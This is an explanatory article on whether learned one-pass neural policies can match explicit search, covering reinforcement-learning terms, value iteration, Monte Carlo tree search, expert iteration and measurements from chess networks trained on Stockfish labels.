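# Acting in one pass without search: whether learned policies can match planning, and when they would count as planning

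## Policies, values and models: the terms of the question

A program that plays chess or steers a robot has to choose a series of actions, each of which affects what it can do later. Some programs choose by explicit lookahead, or search, which means generating the situations that could follow from each action, often more than one step ahead, and comparing them. Others run the current situation once through a trained neural network and act on the output. How far acting in one pass can replace search is partly an empirical question, and researchers have compared the two in board games and robot control. It is also partly theoretical, because a network with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces an answer. And it is partly conceptual, because when a network acts as well as a program that searches, it is not obvious whether the network is planning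 internally or not planning at all.

### States, rewards and policies

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn to act from rewards. Researchers usually model a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in a *state* s, such as a chess position, and takes an *action* a. The environment, which in chess includes the opponent, returns a *reward*, a single number, and a next state s′. The *transition model* P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that transition. In chess the natural reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else.

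A state is Markov if it contains everything about the past that affects the future. Real systems often do not fully meet this condition. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained chess networks on a standard text notation that records the position but not the earlier moves. A chess game can end in a draw when the same position occurs three times, so the earlier moves can affect the result and the networks' input is not strictly Markov.

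The aim is to obtain the largest expected *return*, meaning the sum of all rewards to come. A *discount* γ between 0 and 1 shrinks each reward once for every step of delay:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts.

A *policy* π is a rule that gives an action, or a probability π(a | s) for each action, in every state. The definition covers only inputs and outputs, so a program that searches for a minute before each move also has a policy. It differs from a one-pass network in how it computes the answer and when it does the computing. An *amortised policy* is a learned mapping from state to action that does most of its computation during training, so that each later choice requires little.

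To illustrate these ideas, we can use a deterministic problem with two states, S and T, and a discount factor of 0.9.

| State | Action | Reward | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S | left | 2 | the end |
| S | right | 0 | state T |
| T | up | 5 | the end |
| T | down | 0 | the end |

The system starts in S. The rewards available in S are not enough to decide between left and right, because going right gives no immediate reward but leads to T and whatever rewards are available there.

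### Values and the Bellman equation

The *state value* Vπ(s) is the expected return from state s when the system follows policy π from there on. The *action value* Qπ(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and following π afterwards. Their difference is the *advantage*:

Aπ(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s)

An action's advantage measures how much better it is than the policy's average in that state. Suppose a policy chooses "up" or "down" with equal probability in state T, where their action values are 5 and 0. The state value of T is then 2.5, so "up" has an advantage of 2.5 and "down" has an advantage of −2.5. Under any policy, the advantages in a state sum to zero when weighted by the probabilities of the actions.

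Values always belong to a policy. If the system were certain to go down whenever it reached T, going right from S would be worth nothing, however large the reward for "up". For many purposes the interesting values are therefore those of the best possible policy, which we can write V⋆ and Q⋆. They satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

V⋆(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (R(s, a, s′) + γV⋆(s′))

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. In words, the value of a state under optimal play equals the expected immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. The matching equation for action values is

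Q⋆(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (R(s, a, s′) + γ maxᵦ Q⋆(s′, b))

where b ranges over the actions available in s′. There is one equation for V⋆ per state, so a problem with n states gives n equations in n unknowns, and for a finite problem with γ below 1 they have exactly one solution. Chess has far too many positions for anyone to write the equations out, let alone solve them, which is why approximation by search or by learning comes in at all.

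What a program must do to choose an action depends on which of these quantities it has stored. If it has V⋆, it needs the transition model to work out where each action leads before it can compare the values of the resulting states. It needs to look only one step ahead, because V⋆ already accounts for everything later. If it has Q⋆, it can pick the action with the highest Q⋆ value without using the model. If it has an optimal policy, it needs neither a model nor values.

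Ruoss and colleagues built chess players of all three kinds. Their state-value player scores every position it could move to and chooses the one that is worst for the opponent. Their action-value player runs its network on the current position paired with each legal move, about thirty on average. Both do a *one-step value lookup*, which means they score every legal action with a value network and take the best, without searching deeper. The remaining player imitates the moves of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, and runs its network once per move. Reports of chess "without search" often cover all three, but only the imitator strictly acts in a single pass.

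Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, define a model as reversible access to the dynamics of the problem, whether someone supplied the rules or the system learned them. This differs from the use of "model" for any trained network. With reversible access, a program can compute the result of one action, return to the same state, and try another. A robot in a real corridor has no such access, because after turning left it must carry on from there. Moerland and colleagues also distinguish between local and global solutions. A search typically produces a local solution, which covers the states around the current one and which the program then discards. A learned policy or value function is a global solution because it offers an answer for every state. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, uses both. It searches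 with the rules of the game and stores what it learns in a network.

### From a forward pass to a choice

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set in training, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. One run from input to output is a *forward pass*. The number of layers is the same for every input, so an easy position and a hard one get the same amount of computing. The largest network of Ruoss and colleagues has 16 layers and about 270 million weights. Their imitation networks take in a position as 77 symbols and output 1,968 numbers, one for every move that their notation can express.

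Those output numbers need not be probabilities to begin with. In the usual design they are *action preferences*, also called logits, and the softmax function converts them. If h(s, a) is the preference for action a in state s, then

π(a | s) = exp(h(s, a)) / Σ exp(h(s, b))

where the sum runs over every available action b. Preferences of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 1,000 to all three changes nothing, because only the differences matter.

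A preference therefore need not estimate reward, and in state T preferences and action values can differ widely. The action values there remain 5 for "up" and 0 for "down" however long the system trains. If we used them as preferences, softmax would choose "up" with a probability of about 0.993, and the system would miss the reward about once in 150 visits. A policy that learns its preferences directly from reward can do better by widening the gap between them. Since a wider gap always earns slightly more reward, the preferences never converge.

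Conversely, a program can pass values through a softmax. The action-value player of Ruoss and colleagues does this for its first five moves to vary its games, using a very low *temperature*. The softmax divides its inputs by the temperature before taking the exponential, so a low temperature puts nearly all the probability on the top move. Knowing that a system outputs probabilities is therefore not enough to tell what kind of number it computed them from.

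### Elo ratings

Much of the evidence on one-pass play comes from chess, where strength is usually given as an Elo rating. The system turns a difference in rating into an expected score, in which a win counts 1 and a draw a half. A common formula for a player who leads by D points is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

which gives 0.76 for a lead of 200. FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, uses a printed table instead, with the same figure for leads of 198 to 206 points. After each game the rating moves by K times the difference between the actual and the expected score, where K is 20 for most established players below 2400. Such a player who leads by 200 gains 4.8 points for a win, loses 15.2 for a defeat and even drops 5.2 for a draw.

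FIDE describes the rating scale as arbitrary. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only among players who have met each other or share opponents. On the chess site Lichess, the largest network built by Ruoss and colleagues earned a rating of 2895 when it played only humans and 2299 when it played mostly other programs. If both ratings were on one scale, the 596-point gap would imply that the network should score 98% against itself. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three explanations: humans resign lost positions that programs play on, so the network has more chances to fail to win against programs; the two groups rarely meet, so their ratings may have drifted apart; and programs may exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more. They did not test which of these matters most. The 2895 rating measures how the network performs against people on Lichess and can't be compared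 with a search engine's rating from a different pool.

### Four senses of "match"

The claim that a policy matches a search could mean at least four things, and a result on one does not settle the others.

In the most literal sense, a policy matches planning when it chooses the same action as the planner. Ruoss and colleagues measure this as action accuracy, the share of test positions in which the network picks Stockfish's top move. Disagreement may be harmless, since several moves can be equally good, and their procedure then picks one of them arbitrarily as the "correct" answer. But a single disagreement can also lose a game. A policy that agrees with the planner on 99 decisions in 100 has only about a 37% chance of agreeing on 100 in a row, assuming that disagreements are independent.

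Earning the same return is a different standard, and for most practical purposes the more important one. In chess, Elo is a rough measure of it. I would not infer much about playing strength from action accuracy alone, because networks with similar accuracy can differ widely in Elo. In one experiment, Ruoss and colleagues trained small networks on positions from the same million games, one to predict the value of a position and another to imitate Stockfish's choice of move. Their action accuracies were 58.5% and 56.7%, but the value-based player finished 257 Elo points ahead in a tournament, which corresponds to an expected score of 82%.

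A policy might also keep matching the searcher as the searcher gets more time. One forward pass always takes the same amount of computation, while a search can use extra seconds to build a larger tree, so a tie at one time limit doesn't show what happens at ten times that limit. In the two-state problem, the searcher runs out of futures after two steps, so a correct policy matches it however much time it gets. In chess, a search takes far longer to run out. The result also depends on how the searcher divides its time. Stockfish earned a tournament rating of 2711 when Ruoss and colleagues made it spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move, and 2935 when it could divide 1.5 seconds per position freely, although the total time was about the same. A claim to have matched Stockfish is therefore incomplete unless it states the time limit and how the time was divided.

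Finally, a policy might still match planning when the problem changes. Suppose the reward for "up" in T fell from 5 to 1. A searcher whose model included the new reward would take it into account at the next decision. A policy trained on the old rewards would stay the same until it was trained further, and it might need to change its choice in S even though nothing in S had changed. The comparison is fair only if the searcher's model is up to date, since searching with an outdated model repeats the old mistake with more computation. Coping with unfamiliar states is a less demanding test. Fewer than 15% of the test positions that Ruoss and colleagues used had appeared in the training data, so their networks had to generalise, but the rules and object of chess stayed the same.

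## Explicit lookahead, value iteration and amortised policies

Search does its computing when the agent chooses an action, whereas an amortised policy does most of it during training. Value iteration falls between them, computing the value of every state in advance and leaving only a short comparison for when the agent chooses. All three methods can find the best policy in the two-state problem (right from S, up from T), but they need different inputs and make errors for different reasons.

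### Depth-limited search

In the simplest form of explicit lookahead, a program is given the current state, a transition model, the rewards and a depth d. It generates every state it could reach within d steps and assigns an estimated value to the *leaves*, the states where it stops. Working backwards from the leaves, it adds the reward for each action to the discounted value of what follows, averages over chance events, and keeps the highest total in each state. In a two-player game, it keeps the lowest total wherever the opponent is to move. It then takes the action with the highest total in the current state.

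Suppose the program gives every leaf a value of zero. At depth 1 it compares 2 for "left" with 0 for "right" and goes left. At depth 2 it also generates what follows from T, so "right" is worth 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the program goes right.

The depth-1 search would also have chosen correctly if its leaf value for T had been above 2.22, since 0.9 × 2.22 is about 2. A good leaf value can therefore substitute for depth, which is why a learned value network is so useful to a search. Conversely, a search that follows every line to the end of the game needs no leaf estimates.

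Few programs have enough computing time to do that. With 30 legal moves in each position, there are 810,000 sequences of four moves, two by each side, and 729 million sequences of six. Alpha-beta pruning skips a branch once the program has proved that the branch cannot affect the choice of move. If the program happens to examine the best moves first, the four-move search needs to evaluate only about 1,800 final positions.

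Leaf values can be misleading. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the 2016 version of Stockfish handled this. Stockfish scored a position by adding up weighted, hand-designed features such as material and king safety. Such scores are accurate only in quiet positions, because halfway through a queen exchange one side appears to be a queen ahead. Stockfish therefore ran a small extra search to resolve captures and checks before scoring a leaf.

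### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search grows its tree one branch at a time and returns more often to the actions that look good. In AlphaZero, the search is guided by a network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, which serves as a *prior*, and an estimate of the position's value. For each action in the tree, the program stores the action's prior P, its visit count N and the average value Q of the simulations that passed through it.

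Each simulation has three stages. In *selection*, the program starts at the current state and keeps taking the action with the highest score until it reaches a state outside the tree. In *expansion*, it adds that state to the tree and runs the network on it once. In *backup*, it carries the network's value estimate back along the path, adding any rewards and applying the discount, and updates N and Q for each action. Older versions have no value network, so they play out the rest of the game with random moves and back up the result.

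Researchers call the selection score PUCT. *OptionZero* (2025) gives it in a simple form:

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

The sum runs over all actions b in state s. The first term favours actions that have done well so far. The second favours actions with a high prior and few visits, and the constant c weights this second term. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), the paper that introduced DeepMind's MuZero, c is 1.25 plus a logarithm that grows with the number of visits but adds only 0.04 after 800 simulations.

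PUCT adds values to probabilities, so the values need a similar scale. Dividing all rewards in the two-state problem by 5 makes "left" worth 0.4 and "right" followed by "up" worth 0.9. Suppose the untrained network gives every action a prior of 0.5 and estimates the value of T as zero. With c at 1.25 and ties going to "left" in S and "up" in T, the search runs as follows.

| Simulations | Visits to "left" | Visits to "right" | Q of "left" | Q of "right" |
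| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.72 |

The program usually plays the action with the most visits, so it would go left after five simulations and right after nine. On the third simulation it reaches T but has only the network's estimate of zero to use. On the sixth it finds the reward for "up". After nine simulations, Q for "right" is 0.72 instead of the true 0.9, because the average includes that first poor estimate. A depth-2 search gets 0.9 immediately because it takes the maximum over the actions in T.

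Monte Carlo tree search converges to the best action given enough simulations, but with a limited number, a bad prior can keep it from ever trying that action. If the prior for "right" were 0.01, PUCT would not select it until more than 1,100 simulations had gone left, and AlphaZero used 800 per move in training. The same selectivity makes the method efficient when the prior is good. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and won 28 games of their 100-game match without losing any.

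AlphaZero searches with the exact rules of the game. MuZero replaces them with a learned network that takes an internal state and an action and outputs the next internal state and reward. It checks whether moves are legal only in the current position, not deeper in the search tree, where it can even continue past the end of a game. The learned model lets MuZero search in problems where nobody has supplied the rules, but any error in the model becomes an error in the search.

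### Value iteration

Value iteration needs the whole transition model, all the rewards and a list of every state. It starts with an arbitrary value for each state, often zero, and applies the Bellman optimality equation as an update:

Vₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (R(s, a, s′) + γVₖ(s′))

A *sweep* updates every state once. In the two-state problem, the first sweep gives S a value of max(2, 0.9 × 0) = 2 and T a value of 5. The second gives S a value of max(2, 0.9 × 5) = 4.5. A third changes nothing, so the program stops. Lookahead produced the same values at depths 1 and 2. In general, k sweeps from zero give each state the value that a depth-k search with zero-valued leaves would compute. Value iteration computes the values of all states together and reuses each result, whereas a search from a single state would have to regenerate the tree.

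The sweeps converge because each one shrinks the error. Let e be the largest error in any state's current value. The update averages over next states, which cannot increase the largest error, and multiplies by γ, which reduces it to at most γe. Taking the maximum over actions doesn't increase it either, because if two lists differ by at most γe in every entry, their maxima differ by at most γe. After k sweeps the largest error is therefore at most γᵏ times its initial size. When γ is 0.9, it falls to less than a tenth of that size within 22 sweeps. This is a worst-case bound, and the two-state problem converges much faster because it ends after two steps.

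The program can choose the best action before its values are accurate. After one sweep, it still gives S a value of 2, but if it then compares the actions in S using its value of 5 for T, it gets 4.5 for "right" and chooses that action. If it instead updated T before S and used the new value immediately, it would get 4.5 for S within the first sweep.

Value iteration stores one value per state, so it still needs the model to choose an action. Its weakness is that each sweep updates every state. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, so at a million updates per second one sweep would take about three million years.

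### Amortised policies

An amortised policy for the two-state problem needs to store only "S: right, T: up". It doesn't contain the model, the rewards, or the values of 4.5 and 5 that made those actions best. All the computation needed to find those actions happens during training.

*Imitation* needs a set of states, each labelled with an expert's action a*. Training raises the probability of that action by adjusting the network to reduce −log π(a* | s). This loss doesn't depend on how much a mistake reduces the return. Going left from S reduces the return by 2.5 and going down from T reduces it by 5, but the loss is the same in both states if the network gives the expert's action the same probability.

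*Distillation* from a search can supply more information, because the search produces a visit count for every action as well as a preferred one. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) compared training on the chosen move with training on each move's share of the visits. They used Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, and ran Monte Carlo tree search with random playouts and 10,000 simulations per move on 100,000 positions. The networks trained on chosen moves and on visit shares failed to predict the search's top move about equally often (47.0% and 47.7% of the time), but the one trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. When a search divides its visits between two good moves, that network is penalised only slightly for confusing them, so training can concentrate on positions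 where the choice matters.

Imitation also suffers when the expert's data leaves out states that the imitator will reach. If an expert always went left from S, the data would contain nothing about T, and an imitator that reached T would have no training for it. The usual fix, an algorithm called DAgger, lets the imitator act, records what the expert would do in the states the imitator reaches, and adds those choices to the training data. Anthony and colleagues did this with three further batches of 100,000 positions and gained 120 Elo points. The final network, making one pass per move, won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied, which suggests that the two were close in strength but doesn't show which was stronger.

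*Policy gradient* methods need no expert. The system acts, observes the reward, and makes actions that did better than average more likely. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, give the update for a problem with a single state. If the system takes action a and receives reward R, its preferences change as follows:

H(a) ← H(a) + α(R − R̄)(1 − π(a))

H(b) ← H(b) − α(R − R̄)π(b), for every other action b

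Here R̄ is the average reward so far and α is the step size. Suppose the two actions in T start with equal preferences, the average is 2.5 and α is 0.1. If the system goes up and receives 5, the preference for "up" rises by 0.125 and the preference for "down" falls by the same amount. The probability of "up" rises from 0.5 to about 0.56.

In a problem with several steps, the full return from each state replaces R, which creates a difficulty that search does not have. The return from going right depends on what the policy currently does in T. If the policy goes up less than 44% of the time, "right" is worth less than 2 on average, so the updates in S favour "left". The system then visits T less often and is slower to learn that "up" is the better action there. A depth-2 search takes the best action in T, whatever the current policy would do.

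### Expert iteration

A policy that has learned from a search can then guide that search. Anthony and colleagues call this loop *expert iteration*. The network, or *apprentice*, first plays against itself to produce positions. The search, or *expert*, then computes a training target for each one. A new apprentice learns from those targets, and the expert uses this apprentice to decide which moves to examine. The loop repeats with the stronger expert.

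In Hex, Anthony and colleagues used the network, which had roughly tied with its expert, to guide that expert's search. The guided search won 97% of games against the original. Running the network halved the search speed, but the extra time explains little of this advantage, since the original search won only 56% of games against itself when given twice as many simulations.

*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes expert iteration as a form of approximate policy iteration. Policy iteration alternates between estimating the current policy's values and changing the policy to take better actions under those values. The usual version improves the policy by looking one step ahead. Expert iteration searches several steps ahead, so each round can find a good sequence of moves that no single change would have revealed.

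AlphaZero runs the loop continuously, with one network that outputs both move probabilities **p** and a value v. For every position in a self-play game, it records the search's visit shares **π** and the eventual result z, which is 1, 0 or −1. Training then minimises

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term trains the value to predict the result, the second trains the move probabilities to match the visit shares, and the last discourages large network weights θ. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips to generate the games and 64 second-generation chips to train the networks. The two generations differ in speed, so the chip counts are only a rough guide, but they suggest that most of the computation used to produce the policy went into the searches that generated its training data.

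Search isn't guaranteed to improve the policy in every round. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) points out that it does so only if its value estimates are accurate enough. A poor prior can also prevent improvement. In the case where "right" has a prior of 0.01, an 800-simulation search would give it no visits, and training on that result would lower its probability further. AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors during self-play so that the search tries some unlikely moves.

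*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that AlphaZero's selection rule approximately solves an optimisation problem that rewards high action values and penalises departures from the network's prior. The search therefore produces a policy that balances the network's prior against the action values estimated during the search.

### Planning during training and planning at the moment of choice

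AlphaZero plans while it trains and can plan again before each move. *Decision-time planning* starts when the system reaches a state and ends with an action for that state. *Background planning* instead uses a model to improve a stored policy or value function, usually for many states, before the system has to act in them.

Dyna, an architecture Richard Sutton introduced in 1990, is a clear case of background planning. In the version Sutton and Barto call Dyna-Q, the system learns action values from real experience and records each result in a model. Between real steps, it picks state-action pairs it has tried before, looks up what followed in the model, and applies the same learning update as if the event had happened again.

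Suppose all action values start at zero, each update fully replaces the old value, and the system's first attempt is "right" and then "up". When it leaves S, the value of "right" stays at 0 because the actions in T are still worth 0. The value of "up" in T then becomes 5. Without planning, the system would have to go right from S a second time before the value of "right" increased. Dyna-Q can replay the step from S in its model and raise that value to 4.5 before the next attempt begins.

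Systems vary widely in how much they plan for each real step. Moerland and colleagues give figures of up to 100 simulated steps for Dyna and about 320,000 for AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, based on 1,600 simulations of roughly 200 steps each. The second figure depends on how simulated steps are counted. MuZero stores the states it has already generated and calls its model at most once per simulation, so a search of 1,600 simulations would need at most 1,600 calls.

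Dreamer, a series of systems for control tasks and games, moves the planning entirely into training. It learns its behaviour from "latent imagination", in which a learned model generates sequences of compressed internal states and the policy trains on them (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, *World Models*, 2026). When it acts, Dreamer updates its internal state from the latest observation and runs the policy once. Its predecessor PlaNet had a similar model but no stored policy, and searched for a good sequence of actions at every step.

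A policy that acts in one pass may therefore depend on a lot of earlier planning. Ruoss and colleagues trained their chess model to imitate Stockfish, a separate program that searched every training position to supply the label.

### Borderline cases

Some systems are hard to classify as either search or one-pass action. It helps to ask how many times the network runs for each choice and whether the system generates possible future states before choosing.

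| System | Network runs per choice | Generates future states? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-step lookup with state values | One per legal action | Yes, one step ahead |
| One-step lookup with action values | One per legal action, or one in total | No |
| Value iteration network | One | No, but it computes a value for every location |
| Recurrent network with extra steps | Several | Not by design |
| Precomputed model-predictive control | None | No |
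| Language model that writes out reasoning | One per token | Only if the reasoning describes them |

**One-step value lookup.** A state-value player generates each next position, so it performs explicit lookahead to depth 1. An action-value player generates no next positions, and whether it acts in a single pass depends on the network's design. Ruoss and colleagues' action-value network needs a pass for each legal move, while DQN, an early DeepMind system for Atari games, outputs the values of all actions in one pass.

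*Value Iteration Networks*, by Tamar, Wu and colleagues, builds value iteration into the layers of a network. In one task, the network had to reach a goal on a grid with obstacles. It first turns a picture of the map into a reward for every square. A convolutional layer, which applies the same small set of weights around each square, then computes a value for each possible move from that square. The highest of these becomes the square's new value. The network feeds the values back into the same layer K times, which amounts to K sweeps of value iteration. A final part then chooses a move from the results at the current position.

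The designers set K in advance, so every choice takes one forward pass of constant length. The two-state problem would need K = 2. On a grid, information about the goal travels one square per repetition, so Tamar and colleagues made K proportional to the grid's size. If the goal is more than K squares away, the values computed for the current position cannot reflect it.

The network learns the rewards used inside this module by training on the correct moves, and they need not equal the true rewards as long as they lead to good choices. Tamar and colleagues found that ordinary convolutional networks learned the training maps easily but generalised poorly to new ones, while their own design generalised better. They accept that an ordinary network could in principle learn the right move for every map with enough capacity and data. They claim only that the module can perform approximate value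 iteration, so the architecture alone doesn't prove that a trained network does so.

A recurrent network keeps an internal memory and applies the same layers at every time step. Researchers have let such networks run several times on the same observation before acting, for example in the puzzle game Sokoban. If the network always runs five times, this is equivalent to one pass through a network five times as deep, with repeated weights. If the number of runs can grow for harder positions, this equivalence no longer holds, because the system can use extra time much as a search does. Neither version has an explicit tree, so researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether the extra steps involve future states.

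**Precomputed model-predictive control.** In *model-predictive control*, which is common in robotics and industry, a controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out only the first action, observes the result and plans again. This is ordinary decision-time planning, but for some problems engineers can compute the solutions for all states in advance.

Consider a cart at position x that should be at 0. The controller can move it by an amount u between −1 and 1, and it plans one step ahead to minimise (x + u)² + u², which penalises both the remaining distance and the effort. Without the limits the best move would be u = −x/2. With them, the complete solution is a table of three regions:

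| Position | Move |
| --- | --- |
| x below −2 | u = 1 |
| x from −2 to 2 | u = −x/2 |
| x above 2 | u = −1 |

At run time the controller finds the region that contains x and applies the formula. The same approach works whenever the system and limits are linear and the cost is quadratic (and strictly convex in the actions). In each region, the best first action is a linear function of the state, plus a constant. The table reproduces the planner's choice in every state, but the controller does not simulate any futures when it acts. It is an amortised policy, except that it is calculated instead of trained.

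A small neural network can represent the same rule. If relu(y) is y when y is positive and 0 otherwise, then u = 1 − relu(x/2 + 1) + relu(x/2 − 1) gives the correct move at every position with only one hidden layer of two units. A table of regions can become very large as the horizon grows, because each planned action can be at its upper limit, at its lower limit or in between. With a single control and a horizon of N steps, that allows up to 3ᴺ regions, or 59,049 for ten steps. The engineers must also recompute the table whenever the costs or limits change.

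**Language models that write out reasoning.** A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token takes one forward pass and then becomes part of the input for the next. A model that answers a question with one token and no preceding reasoning has answered in a single pass. If it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning first, more than 1,000 passes contribute to the answer, and the written text carries intermediate results from one pass to the next.

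That is more computation at the moment of choice, but it isn't necessarily lookahead. A model that works through a long multiplication computes in steps without comparing possible futures. It performs explicit lookahead in words if it writes "if I take the pawn, the bishop recaptures", considers another move and then chooses between them, using its own predictions as the transition model.

Other systems do the intermediate work in internal states instead of text. LCDrive, a driving system in Zidan and colleagues' survey, uses explicit lookahead, alternating between proposing actions and predicting their results with a learned world model before it settles on a path. FutureX, another driving system in the survey, turns on its world model only when the scene is complex enough to need it, so it can look ahead for some decisions and not others.

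## Chess: how close a single pass comes to search

Chess provides the most detailed measurements of how much playing strength a network loses when it acts without search. Much of this work starts from Ruoss and colleagues, who tried to distil Stockfish, including its search, into a transformer. They extracted about 530 million different positions from 10 million human games on Lichess, and Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in each position. Computing the 15.3 billion action values in the resulting dataset, ChessBench, would have taken a single machine about 24 years.

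Each label is Stockfish's estimate of the probability of winning, from 0% to 100%. The value networks output a probability for each of 128 equal bins across this range, and the player compares the averages of these distributions. The top bin covers everything above about 99.2%, which caused trouble in won positions.

### What the network learns to predict

An imitator, a state-value player and an action-value player get different amounts of training data from the same games, because each position supplies one best move and one state value but about 30 action values. When Ruoss and colleagues trained small networks on a million games, the action-value player finished 492 Elo points above the imitator and the state-value player 257 above it. When they instead gave each player 40 million training examples, the action-value player's lead over the imitator fell to 252 points, and the state-value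 player's was 264. That 12-point difference is well within the margin of error, so the action-value player had done better in the first experiment mainly because it had more training examples.

The imitator stayed more than 250 points behind either way. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that the best-move label throws away too much information about the other moves. They expect training on the full distribution over moves to close most of the gap, but they did not try it. The value players also compute more when choosing a move, since they run their network for every legal move, and the experiment does not separate this explanation from the first.

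Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers, making the deeper networks narrower so that the number of parameters stayed the same.

| Layers | Puzzles solved |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 54.7% |
| 4 | 40.5% |
| 8 | 79.5% |
| 16 | 81.3% |
| 32 | 79.5% |

With 1,000 test puzzles, sampling error alone is about 2.5 percentage points, so the last three results are indistinguishable. The drop from two layers to four has no obvious explanation and may reflect variation between training runs. Depth clearly helped up to about eight layers, but not beyond that. This is weak evidence about what extra layers can do in principle, because each doubling of depth also made the network narrower.

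### The same network with and without search

The largest ChessBench network finished 412 points behind the version of Stockfish that labelled its training data, an expected score of about 9%. This gap reflects Stockfish's different evaluation as well as its search. A cleaner test keeps the network fixed and changes only how the program uses it. Ruoss and colleagues ran this test on AlphaZero and on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that follows AlphaZero's method. Each pair of players in their tournament played 400 games.

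| Network | Policy alone | One-step value lookup | Search, 400 simulations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Largest ChessBench network | – | 2299 | – |

Search added 693 Elo points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's. At those gaps, the policy alone should score about 2% for AlphaZero and 4% for Leela against the same network with search. Comparing the positions one move ahead accounts for 215 of AlphaZero's added points and 126 of Leela's, and searching deeper accounts for the rest.

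The lookup is simpler than search, but it saved less time than one might expect. AlphaZero's lookup took about 127 milliseconds per move, compared with 293 for its 400-simulation search. Leela's lookup took about 116 milliseconds, the same as its search, while its policy took only about 4. The lookups were slow because they evaluated the legal moves one after another. A better implementation would evaluate them together, so these times are weak evidence of how fast the method can be.

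Leela's network, T82, is almost certainly a transformer, although Ruoss and colleagues call it convolutional, meaning that each layer combines information from neighbouring squares. They list 15 blocks and a width of 768, and note that Leela's website did not document the architecture in detail at the time. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) gives the same dimensions in the name T82-768x15x24h, and describes a transformer with 24 attention heads, which let each square draw on information from any other. A standard convolutional network has no attention heads. AlphaZero's network was convolutional, so the large gain from search appears with both designs.

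The one-step players look closer to search on puzzles than in the tournament. The largest ChessBench network solved 95.4% of 10,000 Lichess puzzles and AlphaZero with search solved 95.6%, yet AlphaZero's tournament rating was 171 points higher. Leela's policy solved only 88.6% but had almost the same tournament rating as the ChessBench network.

### People, programs and "grandmaster level"

The ChessBench network earned a Lichess rating of 2895 in 174 games against people, and 2299 in 228 games that were almost all against other programs. Resignations, separate player pools and tactical mistakes could each explain part of the gap. Chess masters who reviewed the games for Ruoss and colleagues described an aggressive style that sets opponents difficult problems, sometimes with unsound moves. People often miss the refutation in a fast game, but a program that searches usually finds it. Most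 of the network's losses to programs resulted from a single tactical blunder.

The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. Forced mates in three and in five are both certain wins, so both are labeled 100% and fall in the top bin. The network has no record of its earlier moves, so it can start one winning plan, switch to another on the next move, and make no progress. Opposing programs that don't resign sometimes escape with a draw. A discount factor below 1 would make the shorter mate worth more. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) added discounting to a small AlphaZero-style system for this reason, but whether it helps is unresolved.

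Ruoss and colleagues used a different remedy. If the network gave its five best moves more than a 99% chance of winning and Stockfish agreed, the player used Stockfish's choice among the five. They also scored any move that would repeat a position for the third time as a draw. The player that earned the Lichess ratings therefore called a search engine in some won positions and scored every legal move in the others. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, describe one-step value lookup as emulating a search of depth 1. "Without search" is accurate only in the sense that the player built no tree of its own deeper than one move.

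The phrase "grandmaster level" drew more criticism. A forum post, *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, pointed out that the title of grandmaster requires a FIDE rating of 2500 and that Lichess ratings are generally higher. Lichess also does not pair its programs with people automatically, so the human opponents were an unusual group who had chosen to challenge a program. One of the researchers replied that the network had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz, a fast form of chess, and had lost only 2 of 365 games. The sceptic accepted this and changed the post. Another reader, who plays often on Lichess, wrote that most grandmasters have blitz ratings of 2600 to 2800 there.

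These replies are good grounds for claiming grandmaster strength in online blitz, but not in classical chess, where each player has hours. Only the human can use the extra time, so blitz makes the network look strongest. Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" for this reason, noting that nobody has tested any of these networks at classical time controls.

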